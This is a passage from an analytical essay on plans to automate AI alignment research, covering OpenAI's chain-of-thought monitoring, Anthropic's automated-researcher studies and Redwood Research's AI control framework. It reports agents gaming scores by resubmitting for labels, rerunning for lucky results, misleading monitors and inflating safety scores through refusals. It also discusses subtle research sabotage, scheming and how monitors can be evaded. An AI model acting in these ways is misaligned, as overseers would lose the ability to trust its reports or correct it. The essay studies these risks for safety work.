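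An automated researcher would probably also have to work under looser confinement than a model in training. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As models gain broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give a model in internal use access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and a researcher that runs its own experiments will need some of this access. OpenAI would then rely more on the researcher's alignment while using the researcher to work out how to establish alignment. Monitoring would be one of the few checks that did not assume the researcher was aligned, and OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

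### Safety cases for frontier training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

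Several of the guidelines concern monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists a live monitoring system with high recall, which should miss few misaligned actions even if it raises some false alarms. Urgent alerts should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically. Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, which would make the rule behind OpenAI's bet a standard part of the documentation. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress.

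Under the guidelines described in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. Another guideline bears directly on automated research. If a model turns out to be misaligned, its developer should be able to trace every later use of it and undo the effects. In the hypothetical sycophancy experiment, discovering one deliberate bad choice meant doubting all of the agent's other results, and a record of the agent's use would at least let the laboratory identify them.

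OpenAI expects these initial guidelines to change. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to a finished model doing research inside the company. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process and required a safety review before a model could advance from training to internal use, and again before public release. Such a review can establish how monitorable the model was in tests, but the monitors and people who see a particular piece of alignment research still have to judge whether it is honest.

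### The plan as a chain of premises

OpenAI's statements provide some of the premises for an argument for trusting the automated researcher's alignment results. The argument also needs premises that the company has not stated.

| Premise | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| The researcher does its hard thinking in text. | Stated in part. Pachocki attributes "a lot of" a model's capability to written reasoning. |
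| Training gives it no incentive to disguise that text. | Stated for direct incentives, provided that nobody supervises the reasoning. |
| If it intended to mislead, the text would show this. | Inferred. Pachocki makes an exception for tendencies that do not rely on the chain of thought. |
| A monitor would notice, and someone would act in time. | Stated as the purpose of the monitoring system; inferred for research sabotage. |
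| If the monitors find nothing, the researcher worked in good faith. | Inferred. |
| Its alignment results can be trusted. | Inferred. OpenAI states that people judge which results to pursue. |

OpenAI does not claim that monitoring alone establishes the conclusion. It describes its safeguards as layers, so that the failure of one need not be disastrous, and it would be unfair to treat a gap in the chain as a refutation of everything the company does. But each layer has to contribute something, and the chain helps to show where the plan relies on written reasoning for something that nothing else yet provides.

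Honest researchers also make mistakes, so the last step in the chain, from good faith to a trustworthy result, needs ordinary scientific checking however candid the reasoning was. If people can verify a result independently, the motives of whatever produced it matter much less. For example, if another team finds that a training method reduces sycophancy on fresh tests, that evidence does not depend on the inventor's honesty. For clear-cut results like this one, replication could replace most of the chain.

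Readable reasoning is harder to replace for fuzzy results, such as a judgement that an experiment on a weak model reveals how a stronger one will behave. People have to rely on many choices that they did not make, and they cannot reconstruct all of them. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent days to one human day, a researcher who did nothing but check agents' work would have about two and a half hours for each eight-hour agent day. Researchers also have other work to do, and the ratio will presumably rise as agents improve.

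The most doubtful premise is that a model's intention to mislead would show up in its written reasoning. Schulz's first condition is hard to meet for small acts of sabotage, such as the bad learning rate, because a model can carry them out without writing any reasoning. Relying on readable reasoning could therefore give OpenAI reasonable assurance against elaborate deception but leave it exposed to small harmful choices that could each pass as a mistake.

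The step from a silent monitor to good faith depends on how often the monitor would have caught sabotage. Suppose that, before any monitoring, a laboratory puts the chance that a project contains sabotage at 10%, and that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest projects. If it catches 80% of sabotage, a project that passes has about a 2% chance of being sabotaged:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023.

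If the monitor catches only 20%, the figure is nearly 9%, and the laboratory has learned almost nothing from the clean record. The laboratory has to measure the catch rate on research sabotage in particular, because a monitor that reliably spots break-ins may be poor at spotting slanted experiments.

Evidence other than the text could also support the claim of good faith. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Each has limits. Models may recognise a test and respond to what they think it measures, though in one OpenAI study the models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such evidence can lower the estimated probability that the researcher is misaligned in general, so the calculation above would start from a figure below 10%. It is weaker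 evidence of what happened in a particular experiment.

Activation probes might do that, since they look at the model's internal activity whether or not it writes anything. Pachocki hopes to combine them with CoT monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it has the reviewer model, which reads text, check a random 5% of the traffic that the probes clear.

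If OpenAI relies on the automated researcher's written reasoning at all, the premise about incentives must hold. A laboratory can make up for a weak monitor by using a better one or adding a person, but neither can find incriminating thoughts in the reasoning if training has taught the researcher to leave them out. OpenAI also has more control over this premise than over the others, because it decides what its graders see.

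The other premises have to hold until something better than CoT monitoring arrives. In an essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone was "a successor to CoT monitors", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI likewise says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the criteria for passing the first such limit should focus on monitorability.

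An automated researcher would be an obvious candidate to develop that successor. But until the new monitors existed, OpenAI would still depend largely on the old ones to decide whether to trust its work on monitoring. People could instead build the successor before the automated researcher, with help from agents at the level of today's research intern, whose work they can still check. Pachocki's proposed limits would give them more time. Without the limits, the time may be short, since he expects that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026), and that this could speed up AI progress more than it speeds up monitoring.

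## Anthropic's plan for automated alignment researchers

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, co-authored a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which copies of its model Claude did alignment research for five days with little human direction. A larger study followed in August. Anthropic set out its aims for automated alignment researchers alongside both sets of results.

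Anthropic's nearer-term aim is for safety research to keep pace with the rest of AI. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can also speed up alignment research. The longer-term problem is that people will struggle to supervise models smarter than themselves, such as when a model writes millions of lines of code that nobody can follow. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. In August, Anthropic added that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, the company might want it to "directly align its stronger successors".

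For the nearer aim, people can limit models to problems that have a dependable test. Letting a model align its successor requires much more trust, because any flaw it introduced, or chose not to fix, could pass into the system that does the next round of research.

### The spring 2026 experiment

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model acts as a teacher by labelling training examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

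PGR = (student taught by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (student taught with correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, and a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, the PGR is 0.75.

Nine agents built from Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as looking at the student's internal activity. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a remote server that returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work over five days, which cost about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

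The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for far more hours, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. On new datasets, which give a better idea of what the agents had found, their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's own preferences was too crude.

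The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting to the scoring server and checking whether the score went up. Fixing one loophole led to new hacks, and capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

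Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. It concluded that any deployment of automated researchers would need evaluations they can't tamper with and humans to inspect both the results and the methods.

In this experiment, Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and spent far less time verifying them than they would have spent coming up with them. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, which Anthropic calls "alien science". They suggest training automated researchers for legibility. Training only on the finished write-up would make the agents explain themselves better, but also training on the chain of thought would apply the direct pressure that Korbak and colleagues warn about and that OpenAI tries to avoid.

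Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution would help with fuzzy research, where work has no clear score. Even people whose own judgements were unreliable could use it to train automated researchers to judge this work. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that the methods are not yet general enough for this.

### The August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues applied the research loop described earlier to ten alignment failures. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

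closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

They combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On deception, Anthropic's headline comparison is 85% for Claude against 20% for experienced safety researchers. The 85% is the average result of Claude's search over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six individual human proposals, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which means at least one person's idea closed well over half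 the gap.

The 28 researchers also had only up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after a test. The agents could try repeatedly, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what they find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour, so the search could be worthwhile even if people had better ideas on average.

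The two experiments gave different results on how much direction the agents need. In the spring, agents with different starting points made much more progress than agents without them. In August, starting from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference in 30 runs, and neither did giving five agents five different human ideas. If that result holds for harder problems, people will have less reason to help choose research directions, and their influence will come mostly from the tests they set.

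The selected methods transferred reasonably well. They improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. Most also held up in Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for simulating conversations that try to provoke misbehaviour.

In further runs, agents worked on ten failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. The results showed how easily a safety score can mislead. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48%, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The best submission the researchers accepted reached about 22%. Chen and colleagues had added a check for such refusals beforehand, because refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safer. The check accounted for most of the rejections, and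 it worked whether or not anybody knew why an agent had proposed a method.

The part of the study closest to Anthropic's longer-term aim used Claude Sonnet 5 to train a slightly more capable model, an early checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the checkpoint scored 158. The checkpoint had been trained on some alignment-related data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

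This is an impressive result for so little data, but it shows less than it first appears to. Petri was an independent check in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. The figures cover only the ten chosen failures, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The models were also only two points apart, so the result is weak evidence about a successor that is far ahead of its trainer.

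### Thirty-nine attempts at cheating

After the spring experiment, Anthropic expected cheating and looked for it. In August it found 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Anthropic's summary credits Opus 4.8 with the monitoring, but the full report by Chen and colleagues describes two stages, and Opus 4.8 did only the second. Because the transcripts were too long to read at once, a program first split them into chunks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5, and any score of 4 or more flagged the whole transcript. Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full to check whether the agent had cheated.

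Besides the 26 reruns for a lucky score, in ten attempts the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the code monitor. In eight attempts, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. One agent planned to give its training data the same kind of false belief found in a sycophancy benchmark, and wrote "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". The code might have raised suspicion, but that sentence shows that the agent had prepared an excuse.

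How many attempts the monitors missed depends on their recall, the share of real attempts that they catch:

real attempts = 39 × (share of the 39 that are genuine) / recall.

If there were no false alarms, the 39 detections would imply the following totals.

| Recall | Real attempts | Missed | Share of 1,601 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 78 | 39 | 4.9% |
| 20% | 195 | 156 | 12.2% |

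Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, which would mean there were fewer than 78 attempts. But Chen and colleagues give no recall figure in their account of the monitoring. Both of its stages have to catch an attempt for it to be counted. If Sonnet 5 flagged 80% of real attempts and Opus 4.8 confirmed 90% of those, the combined recall would be 72% and the total number of attempts would be about 54. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover attempts that Sonnet 5 missed.

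Anthropic's optimism rests on Opus 4.8's tendency to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but the 39 cases alone cannot establish that tendency. If a monitor depends on incriminating text, most of the cases it catches will contain such text, however many cases without it the monitor misses. Better evidence would come from misconduct that researchers can identify without relying on the agent's reasoning. For example, they could use the logs to list every time an agent submitted the same model twice, then count how often the agent admitted in its reasoning that it was hoping for a lucky score.

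For the study's main results, the missed cases may not matter much. Suppose that 39 attempts went unnoticed among the 1,562 methods that passed. If the ten reported methods were a random sample of these, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one involved cheating:

1 − (1 − 39/1,562)^10 ≈ 0.22.

With only four missed attempts, the chance would be under 3%. The reported methods came from the top of the leaderboard, where successful cheating would put a method, so they are not a random sample. But only one of the 39 known attempts reached a top three, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The reported methods also passed tests that the agents could not see. Undetected cheating would therefore be more of a reason to doubt the automated researcher than to doubt these ten methods. Anthropic needs to know whether automated researchers cheat before it relies on them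 for work that has no such tests.

### When the researcher and the monitor are the same model

Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code before each run and made the final decision on flagged transcripts. Using the same model as researcher and monitor may make the work easier to follow, because a model may be good at following its own shorthand and usual ways of working, but the two may also fail together.

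If Opus 4.8 does not regard something as cheating, it may do it as a researcher and fail to flag it as a monitor. If this were true of a tenth of its actual cheating, recall could not exceed 90%, however carefully or often Opus 4.8 read the transcripts. Sonnet 5 did the first reading, so the monitoring did not rely on Opus 4.8 alone, but both models came from Anthropic and presumably had similar training.

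Written rules reduce the risk that a monitor will accept an agent's justification for cheating. The agent that wanted to rerun its model called this "the rational move", and a monitor that reasoned the same way might have agreed. But the monitor's instructions listed picking the best of many runs as cheating, so it did not have to decide this itself. The list also covered reading hidden test data, tampering with the scorer and using a larger model to write training data. A final category covered any other way of raising the score without making the model safer, which the monitor had to judge for itself. The list is probably incomplete, since the agents' hacks in the spring experiment surprised everyone involved.

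A shared blind spot can arise without any intention to deceive. The problem would be worse if Opus 4.8 had a lasting aim that conflicted with Anthropic's, because the monitor might recognise the misconduct and deliberately let it through. Chen and colleagues report no sign of this and say that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection". Anthropic could not infer from recall measured on such agents how the monitor would perform against one that was trying to evade it.

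Chen and colleagues suggest having automated researchers improve scores on monitorability benchmarks, so that later automated researchers are easier to monitor. This would reward a model for revealing bad thoughts instead of punishing it for them. But the model would still learn what kind of reasoning scores well, and its reasoning might become informative on the benchmarks without becoming so elsewhere.

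### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports consider what its models might do in actual use, including safety research inside the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. The nine routes to catastrophe it examined included widespread sandbagging on safety research and targeted sabotage of it. Samuel Bowman, the report's first author, was one of the four experts who had endorsed the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

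METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the three general claims on which the assessment rested:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

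Readable reasoning is the main subject of the second claim and also supports the third. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 had a deceptive motive, the model would have had to work out how to hide it without any written reasoning, and show almost no sign of it wherever people or monitors were watching. It is hard to say how much the conclusion depends on each claim. METR complained that the report did not make clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

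METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on the second claim. A model might be able to conceal a misaligned goal without writing anything, because concealment could come naturally or be learned in training. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything. Anthropic's claim concerned complex tasks, but concealing a goal and recognising a test are simple ones. METR also said that the report did not explain how complicated it would be to sabotage safety research at Anthropic. If one badly chosen learning rate is enough to sabotage it, a model's inability to hide complicated plans offers little protection.

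The review also found a problem with the reasoning text. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not directly rewarded the chain of thought for pleasing people or penalised it for mentioning misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

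Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to exploit flaws in its tasks by penalising the cases it caught. Such training could teach a model to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of cheating in the reasoning had fallen at the same rate as detected cheating in the code, and argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating. METR did not find this convincing, since nobody knows what rate to expect from a model learning to hide its cheating. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had caused no such trouble.

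That reassurance soon weakened, because by the following spring Opus 4.6 agents were working for days with little supervision, which makes the first of the three claims harder to repeat. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, instead begins with what Anthropic expected from earlier models and from the incentives in training, then turns to its alignment assessment. The model's limited reliability on complex tasks is now one reason to think that it could not undermine that assessment. METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but had issues with the strength of the reasoning in "multiple places".

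In its wider risk report of the same month, Anthropic made a separate claim about the model's abilities, which included that the model can do only limited opaque reasoning, or reasoning without readable text. The report also covers the faithfulness of written reasoning separately, alongside monitoring, studies of the model's internal activity, and exercises with models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Readable reasoning is therefore one of several grounds for the report's conclusions, but some of the others partly depend on it, because an alignment assessment is more convincing when researchers can see whether the model has identified it as a test.

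Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though the company thought the evidence could still support a rating of very low. Training pressure on the chain of thought came up again. In a section heading in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

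### How much Anthropic relies on readable reasoning

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet, but Anthropic has made no comparable statement about its own plan. In April 2025, Anthropic wrote that its findings cast doubt on whether reading the chain of thought would be enough to catch safety problems reliably. But that October, it reported that monitoring reasoning and outputs together prevented current models from pursuing malicious tasks unnoticed. Anthropic also audits its models before release, and it has tried out these audits on models trained to sabotage the company openly.

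The design of the August study fits this more cautious position. The study relied on the operating system, rather than the agents' good behaviour, to keep the hidden test data out of reach, and monitors checked the code before it ran. If the agents had written no reasoning, Anthropic would still have had most of its evidence that the ten methods work. But it would have lost most of its ability to tell why an agent did something, as well as its stated reason for thinking that little cheating went undetected.

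People cannot easily fill that gap. In April, Anthropic called for people to inspect methods as well as results, but by August models did the routine checking. Readable reasoning would matter even more if Claude were aligning a successor, because some of the most important failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

Anthropic's published results depend less on readable reasoning than its future plans do, and it has not protected that reasoning consistently. Bowman and colleagues report that after the 2025 pilot, Anthropic changed its training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic also says that keeping future models highly monitorable is critical. Yet grading pressure was again an issue in the August 2026 risk report. If such pressure affected Opus 4.8, the 39 detected attempts may include few of the kinds that training had taught the model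 to keep out of its reasoning.

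## Plans that assume the AI researcher may be misaligned

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for evidence that their automated researchers work in good faith. AI control lets a laboratory use a model without proof that it is aligned. The laboratory assumes the model may be misaligned and arranges the model's work to be useful while making it hard for the model to do serious harm, even if it tried.

### The control position

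Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argued in January 2024 that AI companies need safeguards that stop a powerful model from causing "unacceptably bad outcomes", even if it tries to. Its main concern was scheming, in which a model hides its aims and acts to gain power later. A company can defend against this through alignment, which means ensuring that the model isn't scheming, and through control, which means ensuring that a scheming model couldn't get past the safeguards. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

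The main argument for control is that people can test it. A scheming model has reason to behave well when someone is watching, so good behaviour cannot rule out scheming. But people can try hard to defeat a set of safeguards themselves to investigate whether a model would be able to. Redwood Research compares control to ordinary company security. A company can't be sure that none of its employees works for a rival, so it limits the damage that such an employee could do.

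Other plans for automated alignment research require a stronger assumption. In the stepwise plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents supplies evidence that the next is not scheming, so the plan works only if the first generation is not scheming. A laboratory that cannot confirm this can still benefit from control.

Control does not guarantee safety. When testers estimate that a scheming model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood Research thinks the real figure is probably 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed something. If the laboratory also thought there was a 10% chance that its model was scheming, the overall risk would be 0.5% to 2%. That is still high for a catastrophe, but the case for control is that it reduces the risk substantially with methods that need no scientific breakthrough.

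Redwood Research also counts catching a model scheming as a success, because clear proof of misalignment would make people much more willing to shut the model down until they had a solution. The goal is to catch a scheming model before it causes a catastrophe, and to use its labour in the meantime to make later models safer. The post gives OpenAI's plan to accelerate safety research as an example of using models this way.

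### Readable reasoning as evidence and as a limit on planning

In AI control plans, a monitor can check the model's chain of thought for evidence of misconduct, as Korbak and colleagues propose, but the monitor depends on what the model writes there.

Readable reasoning also limits how much a model can plan unseen. The language models of early 2024 could do only a little sequential reasoning outside text. Redwood Research argued that if monitors look for any sign of planning against the safeguards, a model that wants to avoid notice has to work out its strategy in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). The people who test the safeguards can think for months, work as a team and use AI assistants. If they find no workable strategy, a model limited to a single forward pass probably won't find one either.

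Fabien Roger had made a similar argument in an earlier forum post, *the translucent thoughts hypotheses and their implications*. He expected the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive work to use language models with fewer than 2,000 layers, which could therefore do fewer than about 2,000 sequential steps in a forward pass. He thought that a plan to defeat humanity would take more steps than that. A human neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person takes minutes to devise a complex deception, which comes to more than 100,000 steps. Roger acknowledged that a trained network may use its steps more efficiently than a brain does, so the comparison is loose.

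A footnote in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) explains why the limit on planning works best when monitors check actions as well as text. An agent whose actions nobody checks could do harm crudely, with little thought. If monitors do check its actions, harmful ones have to be subtle. That usually takes planning, which the model has to write down.

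The text is less useful as evidence whenever it misstates the model's reasons. The limit on planning depends less on the text being accurate. Other researchers had hoped for reasoning that included every important step and whose stated steps produced the answer. Roger thought both requirements were overrated. In his view, a model could be allowed to skip steps on easy problems, or make up a justification afterwards, as long as it could not skip *all* the relevant steps of an extremely hard task. The made-up justifications would cause some false alarms.

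An agent might write that it chose a dataset because the data were clean, when it really chose the first one in the folder. This would mislead anyone who wants to know why the agent picked that dataset, but it would not make the agent any better able to plan a month-long deception without writing down its reasoning.

If a model can plan without text, however, the limit disappears. It could write an accurate account of its honest work while forming a dangerous plan in its internal vectors, and making the text more faithful would not help. This is why Redwood Research wants companies to disclose measures such as opaque serial depth (how many sequential steps a model can compute without passing through readable text), and why Greenblatt was so alarmed by the report about Astra. In 2024, Redwood Research still expected developers to be able to place some useful limits on hidden reasoning, even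 in models less restricted than those of the time.

### Why alignment research is a hard case

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* distinguishes concentrated failures from diffuse ones. A model might breach a company's security with only a few actions, and the company can put its strongest safeguards around them. Research sabotage can be spread over hundreds of ordinary choices, and a laboratory can't know in advance which of them will matter.

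Suppose that a laboratory's estimate of the risk from its next model depends on 20 such choices, and that the agent makes each one in a way that lowers the estimate by 5%. Together they reduce it to

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36,

or little more than a third of what it should be. Honest errors of the same size would tend to fall on both sides and partly cancel. Yet each choice could be one that a competent researcher might defend, so a monitor that judged them separately would have nothing alarming to report.

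This makes it hard to catch a model sabotaging research. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the audits that flagged a project would be correct. A laboratory would not shut down its agents on such evidence, so it would miss the discovery that counts as a success under the control approach.

Laboratories also cannot rely on later results to reveal the damage in time. In most sciences, further work gradually corrects mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, until experiments and the theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Physicists could be wrong for a while without serious harm, but an alignment laboratory may discover its mistake only after it has deployed a misaligned model.

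Evidence from several papers can look much stronger than it is when the papers share an assumption. If ten independent papers each halve the odds that the next model is scheming, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. But ten papers that all depend on the same doubtful assumption may be little stronger as evidence than one paper. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' research to be especially prone to this problem, because copies of a model share their weights and training. Their argument applies even if the agents are not scheming.

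Shared weights also weaken the limit on planning. If every copy of a model has the same slight preference for reassuring results, their work will lean the same way without any plan. A long campaign of sabotage by separate agents would seem to need coordination, and the agents would have to write at least some of that down. METR's worry about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning applies to the shared preference, because monitors looking for coordination would find none. Better checking of the research itself would help, whether or not the slant was deliberate.

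Control is also a less complete goal for alignment research than for other work. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* describes the control agenda as concerned first with safety and only secondarily with usefulness. That order makes sense for an agent that writes routine software, where harmless but useless output costs only money. But a laboratory uses alignment agents to learn how to make the next model safe. If the agents give plausible but wrong answers, the laboratory may avoid disaster now and build a dangerous successor later.

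Redwood Research partly recognised this problem in its early argument for control. It said that far superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, or manipulating scientific results and conceptual arguments would probably defeat control, but it thought early useful models would probably lack such skill. But the human saboteur in the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues showed that sabotage by many small choices may not require superhuman skill.

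### The two-part safety case

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) makes the limit on planning part of a formal argument. Developers have mostly claimed that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, developers will have to argue that safeguards would stop the model, that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not, or that an AI they trust has judged it safe, which is the hardest of the three to argue.

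Schulz's proposal, mentioned earlier, keeps the claim of inability only for the model working without its chain of thought, and adds the claim that monitoring would detect any dangerous reasoning done in text. Let a be the chance that an attempt at catastrophe succeeds without written reasoning, b the chance that one planned in text succeeds if nobody reads it, and m the share of those that monitoring fails to stop. Then, roughly,

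risk per attempt ≤ a + b · m.

If *a* is 0.1%, *b* is 50% and *m* is 2%, the risk is at most 1.1%. If *a* rises to 10% in the next model, even a perfect monitor leaves a risk of up to 10%, so monitoring can't make up for a failure of the inability claim.

To support the inability claim, the developer has to measure the most that the model can do without written reasoning. Underestimates are dangerous because the developer may accept a false inability claim. Schulz notes that models can get some benefit from meaningless filler tokens, perhaps because each one gives them room for more computation, so a test that allows no extra tokens may miss part of what they can do. A model might also underperform on purpose. Some overestimates are harmless. For example, a model that uses its answer as a scratchpad will seem more capable without a chain of thought than it is. If any route to catastrophe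 requires no readable reasoning, the developer needs a separate safety case for it.

The monitoring claim holds only if the best models still do their hard reasoning in text and a reader can tell from that text what they are reasoning about. The monitor must also recognise dangerous reasoning, and someone must intervene in time. The text does not have to be completely faithful, because the safety case still holds if the model includes irrelevant reasoning or does harmless work without writing it down.

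Schulz relies on a finding by Emmons and colleagues that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the chain of thought to reach a result. The medical experiment described earlier is a counterexample, but the safety case can still hold despite small omissions, as long as a dangerous plan has too many steps for the model to leave them all out.

Schulz illustrates the argument with a model that tries to copy itself off its developer's servers. Both claims are harder to support for research sabotage. The developer would have to show that the model needs written reasoning to slant its research enough to get a dangerous successor deployed, but a shared preference for reassuring results might be enough to do this. The developer would also need realistic cases to test the monitor on. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed sabotage to tune their automated grader on, so they relied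 on people to review the transcripts.

### Why the argument holds only up to some level of capability

Redwood Research says its approach, control, "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". It expects models to become very dangerous, and very useful for reducing later risks, before they become uncontrollable, and control is meant for the period in between. That period ends because the people and weaker models checking them have limited abilities. In 2024, Redwood Research was confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, partly because it was not capable enough, and so proposed using it to monitor stronger models. As the gap in capability grows between the strongest models and those that developers can trust on such grounds, the monitors will understand less of what they read.

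The safety case has a similar limit. Schulz suggests that at very high levels of capability, a model may reason with concepts people do not have, and its text may be as hard for them to follow as an advanced mathematical proof is for a layperson. If only other AI systems could follow it, the developer might have to rely on their assessment that the model was safe. This would be close to circular for automated alignment research, because the developer would first have to establish that those systems were trustworthy.

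Roger put the chance that all his hypotheses were true at around 20%, assuming that AI able to automate all cognitive work arrived before 2030. His argument might stop applying if new architectures allowed many more internal steps, or if an AI was so much better than people at hacking or manipulation that it needed no elaborate plan.

Redwood Research gives an illustrative calculation of how much research a laboratory could do before control stopped working. It assumes that safeguards take three months to set up, that the necessary research would take 30 years without AI, and that controllable models speed it up 30 times. The whole programme then takes a year and three months. More dangerous models that sped up research 3,000 times would finish the research in under four days, but the safeguards would still take three months, so using these models would save only about a year.

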